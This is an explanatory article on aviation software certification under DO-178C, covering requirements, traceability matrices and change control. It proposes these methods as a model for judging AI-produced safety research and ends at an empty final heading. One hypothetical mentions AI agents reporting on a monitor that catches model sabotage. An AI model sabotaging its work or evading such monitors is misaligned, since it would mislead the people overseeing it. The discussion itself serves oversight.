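# Requirements-based testing and traceability in safety-critical software certification, and their use for judging AI-produced safety research

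## What software certification is, and why it is compared with judging AI research

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets stated safety rules, made before the product enters service. Aircraft, trains, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants all depend on software whose failure can kill people, and each of these industries has standards for showing that such software is fit for use. Civil aviation has one of the longest-established regimes. Its main guidelines for software are DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Engineers follow DO-178C, or an earlier version, when they write software for an airliner's flight controls, autopilot, fuel management or navigation.

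*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes every form of certification as the scrutiny of an argument. The applicant, the company seeking approval, makes claims about a system's safety and must supply evidence that justifies them. Some of that evidence concerns the product itself, such as test results or mathematical proofs, and some concerns how people built it. In certain industries the applicant must also write out the argument in a document called a safety case. Aviation mostly relies instead on committees of experts, who debated in advance what evidence would be enough. The applicant produces that evidence without restating why it suffices. The committees generally did not record their reasoning, so two NASA researchers later reconstructed it. Their paper, *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), sets out level by level the argument that the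 aviation software standard DO-178C leaves implicit.

### Who applies, who approves, and what they approve

The certification authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The applicant for a new airliner is its manufacturer. Under OpenJurist's copy of *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, the FAA issues a "type certificate" once it finds that an aircraft, engine or propeller is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the regulations. The applicant must itself certify that the design data it submits shows compliance. If a design departs from a standard, the applicant must certify that other features, agreed with the FAA, give an equivalent level of safety.

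The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* lists aircraft, engines and propellers as certifiable products, but not software. The FAA also authorises some individual pieces of equipment, and there too it approves the software as part of the equipment. The danger from a software fault depends on what the software controls and on what else aboard could compensate for the fault. A routine that returns a wrong number is a nuisance in a seat-back screen and may be fatal in a flight-control computer, so nobody can judge its safety by looking at the routine alone.

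The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into seven phases. The applicant first briefs the FAA on the design and files its applications. The FAA then fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that the design must meet, including special conditions for novel features. Next, the applicant writes certification plans that state how it will show compliance with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA evaluates the plans and sets acceptance criteria. While the applicant prepares for manufacture, the FAA audits its quality system. In the test phase, FAA staff check that prototypes match the drawings, review the engineering data and oversee flight tests. The FAA then issues a type certificate, followed by a production certificate, which authorises the applicant to build copies.

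The FAA and the applicant agree on the rules and the method of showing compliance before most of the evidence exists, which leaves the applicant little room to choose a standard that its results happen to meet. The FAA also oversees the software during development. According to Rushby, much of the oversight is done by Designated Engineering Representatives, specialists approved by the FAA but employed by the companies, who review the software at set stages.

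### How the severity of a failure sets the evidence

Before deciding how carefully to develop a piece of aircraft software, engineers work out what could happen if it went wrong. For each aircraft function, they consider loss, malfunction, and unintended operation; Rushby notes that the last two are often worse than loss. The resulting state of the aircraft and its occupants is called a "failure condition". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity, and the more severe the class, the rarer the condition must be. The average probability per flight hour must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less for a catastrophic condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

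Rushby gives two derivations of the one-in-a-billion figure. The first starts from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions. For none of them to be expected in the fleet's lifetime of 10⁷ flight hours, each can have a probability of at most about 1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second derivation starts from the accident record of aircraft that predate heavy use of software. They had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from system failures, a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing that rate among the same 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹.

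Neither derivation fits a modern airliner well. Recent types have production runs in the thousands and fly more hours over longer lives, and the first derivation would give 10⁻¹⁰ for a fleet ten times as large. The number remains in use as a convention. The FAA treats it as an aid to engineering judgement and regards a calculation alone as generally insufficient to show that a condition is extremely improbable.

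Testing cannot establish such a rate for software. The FAA explains that engineers may be unable to determine all the states a complex system can be in, and that even where they can, the number of tests may be impractical. It therefore accepts "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the implementation. The severity of the worst failure condition to which the software could contribute determines the software level, a grade from A to E, and the level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply. Each numbered objective is something the applicant must show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements written for it. Some objectives also require independence, which means that a person or tool other than the author of an item must check it.

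| Software level | Worst failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability of the condition, per flight hour | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | 18 |
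| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work for the crew | No calculation required | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | 0 | 0 |

The steps between levels are uneven. Going from D to C adds 36 objectives, largely because the applicant must now account for the software's internal design as well as its outward behaviour. Going from B, which covers software that could injure a few people, to A, which covers software that could destroy the aircraft, adds only two. The main difference between B and A is that the number of objectives needing independence, meaning that someone else must do the checking, rises from 18 to 30.

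The table's fourth column is about how often things fail, but the objectives are about whether the software is correct, and higher levels demand more evidence of correctness. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure, and Rushby calls this a conundrum. Rushby takes up an answer from earlier work on software reliability, in which software is "perfect" if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a given program is perfect, but the additional work at Level A justifies a higher degree of belief that it is than the work at Level B does. An estimate of the chance of failure can then start from the chance that the program is imperfect. This makes sense of the scheme, although the probability is a judgement and not a measurement, and Rushby adds that the topic has received little attention.

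### The history and standing of DO-178C

RTCA, a US standards organisation, published the first DO-178 in 1982 and a revision, DO-178A, in 1985. The first version sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential, and the second used three numbered levels. DO-178B, published in December 1992, was a complete rewrite. As Holloway and Graydon recount, it introduced levels A to E and the tables that summarise each level's objectives. A joint committee of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE began work on the next revision in 2005 and finished in November 2011. The committee was told to stay compatible with DO-178B where it could, so DO-178C is an update. Four new companion documents came out with it, on qualifying software tools, developing software from models, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof applied to software). Writing on DO-178B often gives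 slightly different numbers of objectives. Rushby, for instance, counts 66 at Level A and 28 at Level D.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the airworthiness regulations. An applicant who chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. A company with a sound record under DO-178B may keep its old processes for new software if they have no known deficiencies and it has already used them in a certified product at the same level or a higher one. European policy is nearly identical. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), an applicant may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. Equivalence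 can be hard to show because an applicant replacing one of the standard's objectives has to satisfy its intent, and Rushby points out that the drafters never explicitly stated the intent of most objectives.

Other industries have similar standards. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronic systems in general, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, IEC 62304 covers medical device software, IEC 60880 covers the most safety-critical software in nuclear plants, and EN 50716 covers railways. Under each standard, developers grade the software by the harm it could do, the grade determines how rigorous the work must be, and the developers keep records that let someone else check it. The details and terms differ. For example, IEC 61508 has four "safety integrity levels", while ISO 26262 has levels A to D, with D the strictest. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues,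 2019) compared DO-178C with Common Criteria, a computer security standard, partly through interviews with 18 practitioners. Under both, the vendor produces the evidence, evaluators check it, and another body oversees the evaluators.

### Verification, validation and the chain of evidence

Two words that sound alike name different questions. Verification asks whether a product meets its requirements. Validation asks whether they are the right requirements.

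Rushby's example of fuel management shows the difference. An aircraft carries fuel in several tanks, and the fuel has to stay distributed so that the aircraft remains balanced, the structure is not overstressed and the engines keep their supply. Engineers turn these needs of the whole aircraft into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, such as start a transfer pump when the fuel in two tanks differs by more than a set amount. Low-level requirements then give the exact comparison, timing and limits, so that a programmer can write the code without further information. To test the pump requirement, a tester sets up an imbalance above the limit and checks that the software issues the pump command. The tester takes the expected result from the requirement, because a test copied from the code could pass even if the code were wrong. Engineers record connections, called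 trace links, between each requirement and its code, tests and test results, and they keep all of these items in approved versions so that the links stay accurate.

Verification compares each item in this chain with the one above it. If the set amount was wrong from the start, the code would still match the requirement and every test would pass, but the aircraft would fly out of balance. Only validation, which here means checking the pump rule against what the aircraft needs, could catch the mistake. DO-178C is mostly about verification. Holloway and Graydon found that its adequacy depends on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements, both of which other engineers must supply before the software work starts.

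### Why the comparison with AI research arises

AI systems now do a measurable share of the research at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, a figure Campbell (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied widely around this average. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved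 checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the code that runs a finished model for its users.

These figures are for AI research and development in general. Part of that work is safety research, and AI systems can do much of its design, experiments, analysis or writing too. Someone then has to decide which results to rely on. Suppose a team of AI agents reports that a new monitoring method catches almost every attempt by a model to sabotage its work, and a company wants to release a model based on that report. The people who must decide whether to rely on it are in a position similar to that of an aviation authority. They cannot redo all the work or wait for a disaster to test the claim, and the evidence comes from a party that wants them to accept it. Aviation authorities have been making this kind of decision for more than forty years, so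 their methods are worth examining.

Certifying a research result differs from certifying an AI system. Certifying a result, which might be a claim, a measurement, a proof or a software tool, means judging whether it is sound enough for its intended use. Certifying an AI system means judging whether it is safe to train, deploy or leave unsupervised. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and report incidents, which concerns the company and its systems rather than any particular finding. An untrustworthy AI system may still produce a proof that a proof-checking program confirms, and a well-behaved one may make an honest mistake in its statistics. OpenAI's spread of success rates also supports this distinction, since a general record of reliability is only weak evidence for any one result. Aviation makes a similar distinction. The type certificate is for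 a design, and the FAA judges the company's ability to build it separately, in the production certificate.

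## Writing requirements down and controlling changes to them

In certified avionics, requirements start from what could go wrong. An invented example uses ground spoilers, which are panels on top of an airliner's wings that rise after landing. They remove most of the wings' lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. If the panels rose just before touchdown, the aircraft could drop out of the air, and if they stayed down after touchdown, it could run off the end of the runway.

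### From hazard to code

Safety engineers assess these hazards before anyone writes software. They would probably class spoiler deployment in flight as catastrophic and failure to deploy as somewhat less severe. The more severe hazard sets the software level, so the spoiler software would be Level A.

Systems engineers then write requirements for the whole spoiler system, including its panels, hydraulics, sensors and cockpit lever, and allocate some of them to software. DO-178C does not cover this work. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises separate guidelines for it, the engineering society SAE's ARP4754A, which include validating the requirements. The latest revision is *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023).

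The main system requirement in the example is that the spoilers deploy when the system is armed AND (weight is on the wheels OR wheel speed exceeds a threshold). Pilots arm the system before landing, and either of the other two conditions then shows that the aircraft is on the ground. Wheel speed matters after a gentle landing, when the wings may still carry so much of the weight that the landing gear barely compresses, but the runway has already spun up the wheels.

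Software engineers, often at a supplier, turn the system requirement into high-level requirements. Designers turn those into low-level requirements, and programmers write the code.

| Item | Usual author | Text for the ground spoilers |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-1 | Systems engineers | The ground spoilers shall deploy when the system is armed AND (weight is on the wheels OR wheel speed exceeds 60 knots), and at no other time. The software shall add no more than 200 milliseconds to the response. |
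| High-level requirement HLR-1 | Software requirements engineers | The software shall issue the deploy command within 200 milliseconds when ARMED AND (WEIGHT_ON_WHEELS OR wheel speed above 60 knots) becomes true. |
| High-level requirement HLR-2 | Software requirements engineers | The software shall not issue the deploy command while that expression is false. |
| Low-level requirement LLR-1 | Software designers | On each cycle, set DEPLOY to true if ARMED AND (WEIGHT_ON_WHEELS OR WHEELS_FAST) is true. Otherwise set it to false. |
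| Derived low-level requirement DLR-1 | Software designers | Read the wheel speed every 20 milliseconds. Set WHEELS_FAST to true when the last three readings all exceed 60 knots. Otherwise set it to false. |

The code for LLR-1 is a single line that almost copies the requirement. A real set of requirements would be much longer, partly because it must also cover abnormal conditions, such as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) tells the agency's engineers to check that applicants have written such requirements.

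Each item has to pass a review. Reviewers compare the high-level requirements with the system requirements, and check that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent with one another, verifiable and traceable. "The software shall respond promptly" is not verifiable, because no test result could clearly violate it, whereas a delay of 250 milliseconds clearly violates HLR-1. If another requirement used a threshold of 50 knots for the same decision, the set would be inconsistent. A traceable requirement has a trace link to the one it came from. Reviewers do similar checks on the low-level requirements, comparing them with the high-level ones, and on the code, comparing it with the low-level requirements and the project's coding rules. None of these software reviews would reveal that 60 knots was the wrong speed to begin with, and wrong requirements have contributed to accidents.

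Some applicants have tried to save effort by merging high-level and low-level software requirements. DO-178C allows a single level, but the applicant may have to justify it. The FAA tells its engineers to treat one system requirement linked to an inordinately large number of merged requirements as a warning sign. Reviewers then have to compare detailed requirements directly with the system requirement's broad purpose, and can easily miss behaviour that someone added. Level D software is an exception because DO-178C does not require low-level requirements for it.

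### Why derived requirements go back to the safety engineers

DLR-1 includes reading intervals and three readings in a row, which are in neither SYS-1 nor the high-level requirements. The designer added them because electrical noise can produce a single false reading, and one false reading should not be able to raise the spoilers in flight. Engineers call this a derived requirement, which is a confusing name because such requirements cannot be derived from the level above. The FAA guide's examples are just as mundane, such as how often a monitoring routine repeats its check when the system requirements do not specify this.

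Small technical choices like this can affect safety in ways the designer lacks the information to judge. If the wheels pass 60 knots just after a reading, the software waits 20 milliseconds for the next reading and 40 more for the two after it, so DLR-1 can delay deployment by up to 60 milliseconds. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers about 4 metres in that time. Requiring more readings would protect better against noise but use up more runway. The designer knows about the noise, but the safety engineers know how much runway the aircraft can spare and what other protection exists against deployment in flight. Their original assessment could not have covered DLR-1 because it did not exist yet.

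DO-178C therefore requires the developer to record the reason for each derived requirement and send the requirement to the people responsible for the system, including those who do the safety assessment. They may accept the requirement, reject it, or change the system requirements to account for it. DO-178B required the developer to send derived requirements only to the people doing the safety assessment. The FAA tells its engineers to look for evidence that the developer sent the derived requirements and that the systems engineers replied.

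### The plan and the staged reviews

For software, the applicant and the authority record their early agreement on how to show compliance in a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. The applicant uses this plan to describe the system and its software, justify the software level, explain how it will satisfy each applicable objective, and point out anything unusual, such as reused software. Four more detailed plans cover development, verification, configuration management (control of versions and changes) and quality assurance. The applicant also writes standards for its own requirements, design and code if the software is above Level D. At the end of the project, it submits a Software Accomplishment Summary, which the FAA guide describes as essentially a completed version of the first plan. The authority can compare the two and ask about any differences.

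The authority also reviews the work while it is under way. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), written for DO-178B and since replaced, set out four reviews that many engineers still use as a template.

| Review | Timing | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | After the applicant had finished and checked its initial plans and standards | Whether following the plans would satisfy all the applicable objectives |
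| Development | With typically at least half of the requirements, design and code complete | Whether the team was following its plans, and whether the code could be traced back to the system requirements |
| Verification | With typically at least half of the tests and other checks complete | Whether the testing would cover the requirements and the code sufficiently |
| Final | After the final build and all verification | Whether the finished version met every objective, with all problem reports addressed |

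If an applicant planned to work out its expected test results by reading the code, the FAA could object at the planning review, before the applicant ran thousands of worthless tests. By the two middle reviews, the FAA could see real work, and the applicant still had time to correct a bad habit before it spread to the other half of the work. The FAA separated "findings", which were failures to meet an objective, from "observations", which were suggestions that the applicant did not have to act on before approval.

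The FAA no longer prescribes these four steps. It deleted part of the review chapter in 2017 "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews" (*Software Approval Guidelines*, 2017). Under the *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the scope and number of reviews, "if any", depend on factors including the software level, the novelty of the design and methods, and the applicant's experience. Reviewers work mainly by sampling. They might follow one system requirement through the software requirements, design and code to the test results.

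On the 2011 version's scoring sheet, the FAA gave points for past certification projects, a clean service history, simple and familiar designs, and experienced reviewers with light workloads. For Level A software, a score below 130 meant high FAA involvement and a score above 130 meant medium involvement, but no score could reduce it to low. A good record could therefore reduce the FAA's scrutiny, but the applicant still had to meet the same objectives.

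### Requirements are baselined, not frozen

DO-178C has no rule that requirements must be complete and final before coding starts, although people often assume it does. It specifies what a developer must achieve and leaves the choice of development model open, as Umer (2025) explains in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*. Aerospace companies have mostly used the "waterfall" model, which finishes each phase before starting the next and makes late changes expensive, and this may explain the assumption. Umer compared a waterfall project with one that developed Level A software in short repeated cycles. The second project needed 76% less effort per requirement and had less than half the defect density while meeting all the Level A objectives, although the repeated cycles added verification work. A single pair of projects cannot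 show how much of the difference came from the method, but it does show that Level A software can be developed in short cycles.

DO-178C requires a baseline, which is an approved and recorded version that people may change only through a controlled procedure. Without one, a test report means little, because nobody can be sure which version of the requirement the tester used. Plans can change too, if the authority agrees. DO-178C requires a developer to record, approve and track changes only when they lead from one baseline to the next, and the FAA guide adds that temporary or exploratory baselines are outside the standard's scope. Engineers can therefore try out ideas before deciding which version to submit as evidence. This freedom matters even more in research, where the requirements may be unknown at the start.

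### One change, step by step

Suppose flight tests of the spoiler system reveal bursts of sensor noise lasting up to 70 milliseconds. With a reading every 20 milliseconds, one burst can corrupt four readings in a row, and DLR-1 requires only three. If the system is armed, a burst could deploy the spoilers in the air. The code does what DLR-1 specifies and has passed all its tests, so the fault is in the requirement.

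An engineer first writes a problem report. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) describes four states for such a report. It is "recorded" once someone has documented the problem, "classified" once someone has put it in a category, "resolved" once the developer has corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the result, and "closed" once a formal review has confirmed that the solution works. There are also four main classes, from highest to lowest priority:

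- "Significant": the problem could lead to a catastrophic, hazardous or major failure condition, or affect compliance with operating rules.
- "Functional": it could affect how something works, without such severe effects.
- "Process": the team departed from its agreed process in a way that cannot affect safety or function.
- "Life-cycle data": there is a defect in a document or other record, with no such effect and no fault in the process.

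If a problem fits more than one class, the applicant must use the highest. For example, EASA does not let a team that forgot to finish verifying a requirement classify the problem as "process", because nobody yet knows whether the unverified behaviour is dangerous. The spoiler report is clearly "significant". The applicant must resolve a significant problem before approval unless it can show, through mitigation or other justification, that the effect on safety is acceptable. Less serious reports can stay open if the applicant documents them and explains why they are harmless, so a certified aircraft may fly with known software defects.

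The designer proposes raising the number of readings from three to five. Five readings span 80 milliseconds, longer than any burst seen in the tests. Before anyone edits the code, the team does a change impact analysis. Under EASA's guidance, the analysis starts by naming the baseline the change will build on, the problem reports it will fix and any new functions. It then covers effects on the software level, tools, hardware, interfaces, requirements, design and code. It must include items the change affects indirectly, as well as those the team will edit.

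For the spoilers, the trace links lead from DLR-1 to the code that counts the readings, the tests of that code and, because the change affects timing, the tests of HLR-1. The worst-case delay from the readings rises from 60 to 100 milliseconds. The total delay can still stay within the 200 milliseconds that SYS-1 allows if the rest of the software is fast enough. DO-178C also requires the team to assess the effect on the system requirements and report it to the systems engineers. Because DLR-1 is a derived requirement, the new version also goes back to the safety engineers, who must decide whether the longer delay is acceptable.

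Once they agree, the team updates the requirement, code, tests and trace links and records them together as a new baseline. DLR-1 now requires five readings. The team then repeats the verification that the analysis identified. Reviewers check the new text and code, and testers run new tests with noise bursts of different lengths. They also rerun the timing tests and some older tests, in case the change broke something that used to work. A review board then typically confirms the solution and closes the report.

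The same steps apply after the aircraft enters service, but the authority must also decide how closely to review changes. Under its 2011 guidelines, the FAA could approve an applicant's procedure for classifying changes as major or minor, and the work on minor changes then needed no further FAA review. The guidelines' examples of changes that could harm safety included ones that left less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time spare. In 2018 the FAA removed the chapter containing these provisions, partly because newer guidance covered some of the same topics.

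### Approving future changes in advance

In the spoiler example the authority learns of a problem and its solution only after someone has found them. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. AI models often improve when developers retrain them on new data, and a full application for each new version would discourage useful updates. A manufacturer can instead include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts:

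- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

Imagine software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its maker expects to retrain the model when hospitals buy new types of scanner. In the plan, the maker specifies which parts of the model may change, what data it will use for retraining and testing, how many strokes a new version must detect, how many false alarms it may raise, and what happens if it falls short. The maker also has to consider possible harms, such as worse performance on the older scanners. The FDA reviews all this together with the device. If a retrained version meets the agreed conditions, the maker can release it without applying again. It would need a new application if it wanted the software to detect tumours as well.

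The plan is useful only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee and knows how to test. The maker of the stroke software can set a minimum detection rate years in advance, because doctors already know what a stroke is and can label the test scans. The spoiler team could not have specified its change in advance, because it did not know that noise could last 70 milliseconds. It could only have agreed on a procedure for handling surprises, which aviation's change control provides.

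The FDA issued a draft of its policy in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version dates from August 18, 2025, according to Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*. It applies to all three main routes to the US market: the 510(k) route for devices similar to one already on sale, the De Novo route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a change still needs a new application and includes a flowchart to help decide. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance of this kind creates no legally enforceable duties. Manufacturers may therefore propose a different approach, much as an aircraft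 maker may propose an alternative to DO-178C.

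## Linking every requirement to code and tests

When the spoiler team changed its wheel-speed readings, it used the trace links to find the code and tests it had to revisit. The links also help to show that software meets all its requirements and does nothing else. Engineers trace forward from each requirement to its code and tests to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested. They trace backward from each piece of code to a requirement to find code that doesn't serve any requirement.

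DO-178C requires two-way links between six pairs of items:

- system requirements and high-level requirements
- high-level and low-level requirements
- low-level requirements and source code
- requirements and test cases
- test cases and test procedures, the written steps for running them
- test procedures and test results

Code and tests are linked only through the requirement, because the tester is supposed to work from the requirement and not from the code. According to the FAA, reviewers already checked links in both directions under DO-178B, although its text did not make this duty clear. DO-178C made the links a separate record, called trace data, that the applicant must keep.

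### A trace matrix with two gaps

Engineers often lay out the links in a table called a trace matrix. This one continues the spoiler example and has two deliberate gaps.

| Item | Comes from | Leads to | Test | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLR-1 (deploy within 200 milliseconds) | SYS-1 | LLR-1 | T-1 | Pass |
| HLR-2 (do not deploy otherwise) | SYS-1 | LLR-1 | None | None |
| LLR-1 (set DEPLOY) | HLR-1, HLR-2 | Routine SET_DEPLOY | T-2 | Pass |
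| DLR-1 (five fast readings in a row) | Derived; reason and safety engineers' reply on file | Routine CHECK_SPEED | T-3 | Pass |
| Routine RAISE_PANELS | None | Not applicable | None | None |

DLR-1 is a derived requirement, so its lack of a parent requirement is not a gap. An auditor would look instead for the recorded reason for the requirement and the safety engineers' reply.

The first gap is that HLR-2 has no test, even though it guards against the worst hazard in the example, the spoilers rising in flight. The auditor would first ask whether a suitable test exists and someone forgot to link it. For instance, T-2 may include cases in which the command should stay off. If no test exists, the team has to write and run one before the applicant can claim that its tests cover the requirements. The auditor would probably also check other "shall not" requirements, since testers who overlooked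 one may have overlooked more.

The second gap is RAISE_PANELS, a routine that raises the spoilers when a technician holds down two buttons. A programmer may have added it to test the hydraulics in the laboratory, in which case it should be removed. Or mechanics may need it to raise the panels for inspection, in which case someone has to write the missing requirement, and the safety engineers have to consider what would happen if the routine ran in flight. Until the routine is removed or assessed, the aircraft has a way of raising its spoilers that no safety assessment has covered.

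### Dead code, deactivated code and code that the compiler adds

DO-178C uses the term "extraneous code" for code that traces to no requirement. RAISE_PANELS is extraneous if nobody can justify it, even though it runs. Dead code is a kind of extraneous code that exists by mistake and cannot run in any operational configuration. If someone had deleted the button handling and left the routine behind, RAISE_PANELS would be dead code. The developer has to remove extraneous code and work out whether any checks need repeating as a result. This includes code that cannot run, because a later change could make it reachable again without anyone having tested it.

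Deactivated code does trace to a requirement, and its designers intend it not to run, at least in some configurations. A supplier might sell one spoiler computer for two aircraft models and use a wiring pin to select the right routine for each. The routine for the other model can stay, but the developer must show that it cannot run by accident and test it in the configuration that uses it. Two identical routines can therefore fall into different classes if only one has a requirement. The FAA notes that DO-178C corrected "numerous misconceptions" about deactivated code and listed items that people often mistake for dead code, such as a version number embedded in the program.

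The links in the matrix stop at the source code that programmers write, but the aircraft runs object code, which a compiler produces from the source. A compiler sometimes adds instructions, for example to fill memory with zeros at start-up or to check that a value is within range. Measuring the tests against the source code does not show whether they exercised these additions. At Level A, the applicant must therefore find any object code that does not trace to source code and verify it separately. Engineers commonly compile samples of each kind of statement that the project allows and compare the output with the source. The FAA groups this verification among DO-178B's "hidden objectives", which the standard's text implied but its tables of objectives left out. DO-178C lists it explicitly, and it is one of the two objectives that separate Level A from Level B.

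### What a complete matrix proves

Suppose the team writes a test for HLR-2 and removes RAISE_PANELS. If the links are accurate, the auditor can now conclude that the team left out no requirement and added no routine that lacks a requirement. This establishes completeness only relative to the requirements.

A test can be linked to a requirement and still miss an error in the code. If the programmer typed AND instead of OR in SET_DEPLOY, the spoilers would deploy only when weight is on the wheels *and* the wheels are spinning fast. T-2 sets all three conditions to true, then all three to false, and the faulty code gives the right answer both times. T-2 would pass and the matrix would have no empty cells, but the spoilers would stay down after a gentle landing, with the wheels spinning fast under little weight.

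Like the software reviews, the matrix cannot reveal a wrong requirement, such as a badly chosen wheel speed.

The usefulness of traceability also depends on how specific the links are. If a requirement is linked to a 2,000-line file, that file could contain a lot of behaviour that nobody requested. Measuring structural coverage can expose some of it by showing which code the requirements-based tests never reached.

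### How links go wrong

In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein defined traceability as the ability to follow the life of a requirement forwards and backwards, including back to its origins. Drawing on work with more than 100 practitioners, they found that most of the trouble people blamed on poor traceability came from the period before anyone had written the requirements specification. Engineers could not find out where a requirement had come from or why. The spoiler matrix has the same gap, because it starts at SYS-1 and does not record who chose 60 knots or on what evidence.

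Correct links can also become outdated as code and requirements change. If a programmer splits CHECK_SPEED into two routines and updates only one link, the other routine looks like extraneous code. If the requirement changes from three readings to five and nobody reruns T-3, the matrix still lists the pass from the old version. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes this gradual decay and argues for checking links continuously. Rempel built a prototype tool that could repeat its checks whenever someone changed an item. The work was partly motivated by the "Big Freeze", in which the cost of reassessing and recertifying a product discourages its maker from changing it.

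Many teams do not create the links during development. Rempel describes traceability in practice as rarely planned and often an afterthought, even though safety standards require it. Rempel also cites an earlier analysis of the trace records that medical device companies had submitted to the FDA. The companies had all tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing or redundant, and problems with the level of detail made it hard to understand why individual links existed. Those companies knew that a regulator would read their records, so traceability in unregulated projects is probably worse.

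Filling in links shortly before an audit can be worse than leaving them out. An engineer who finds the empty cell beside HLR-2 can easily fill it by linking the requirement to T-1, since both concern the deploy command. The matrix is then complete, but T-1 never checks that the spoilers stay down, and that gap is now much harder to see. Anyone linking research claims to data after the fact would face the same temptation. The programmer who writes a routine knows which requirement it is for, but someone who reconstructs the link months later may have only similar wording to go on.

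In Rempel's survey, thirteen specialists rated 14 kinds of traceability problem from 1 (minor) to 5 (major). Missing links and wrong links both averaged 3.69, and superfluous links averaged 3.15. A simple program can find missing links by listing every empty cell, but finding a link to an irrelevant test usually takes someone who reads both the requirement and the test.

### Whether links improve the software

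The best evidence that trace links help developers comes from a controlled experiment by Mäder and Egyed (2015), *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* Mäder and Egyed gave 71 people real maintenance tasks on two existing programs, a project scheduler and a healthcare records system. The participants had trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper, so that the results would depend more on understanding the problem than on programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

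These effects are large, and the experiment's design makes it reasonable to attribute them to the links. The experiment is most relevant to change impact analysis, where an engineer has to find the right places in someone else's code. However, it only compared having links with having none, and a developer who trusted an outdated link might do worse than one who had no link. It also measured how well people made changes rather than the safety of a finished product.

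In *Preventing Defects* (2016), Patrick Rempel and Patrick Mäder analysed development records from 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. They found that components with more complete links tended to have fewer defects, and the relationship was statistically significant.

A study of this kind cannot show that the links prevented the defects. Careful developers may both keep their links up to date and write better code. Defects could also cause poor links, since a component with many defects needs many repairs, and links can become outdated with each repair. The design may matter too. *Traceability metrics as early predictors of software defects?* (2017) examined requirements that several components share and components that serve several requirements. If such designs are harder both to link and to get right, poor links and defects would appear together even if neither caused the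 other. Statistical adjustment can address some of these possibilities, but only for factors that someone has measured.

Open-source developers also mostly record links because they find them useful, while certification applicants have to record them. The correlation therefore gives little guidance on what happens when a regulator makes a reluctant team record missing links. To find out, researchers would have to assign teams at random to different traceability rules and follow their products for years.

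### Links that language models recover

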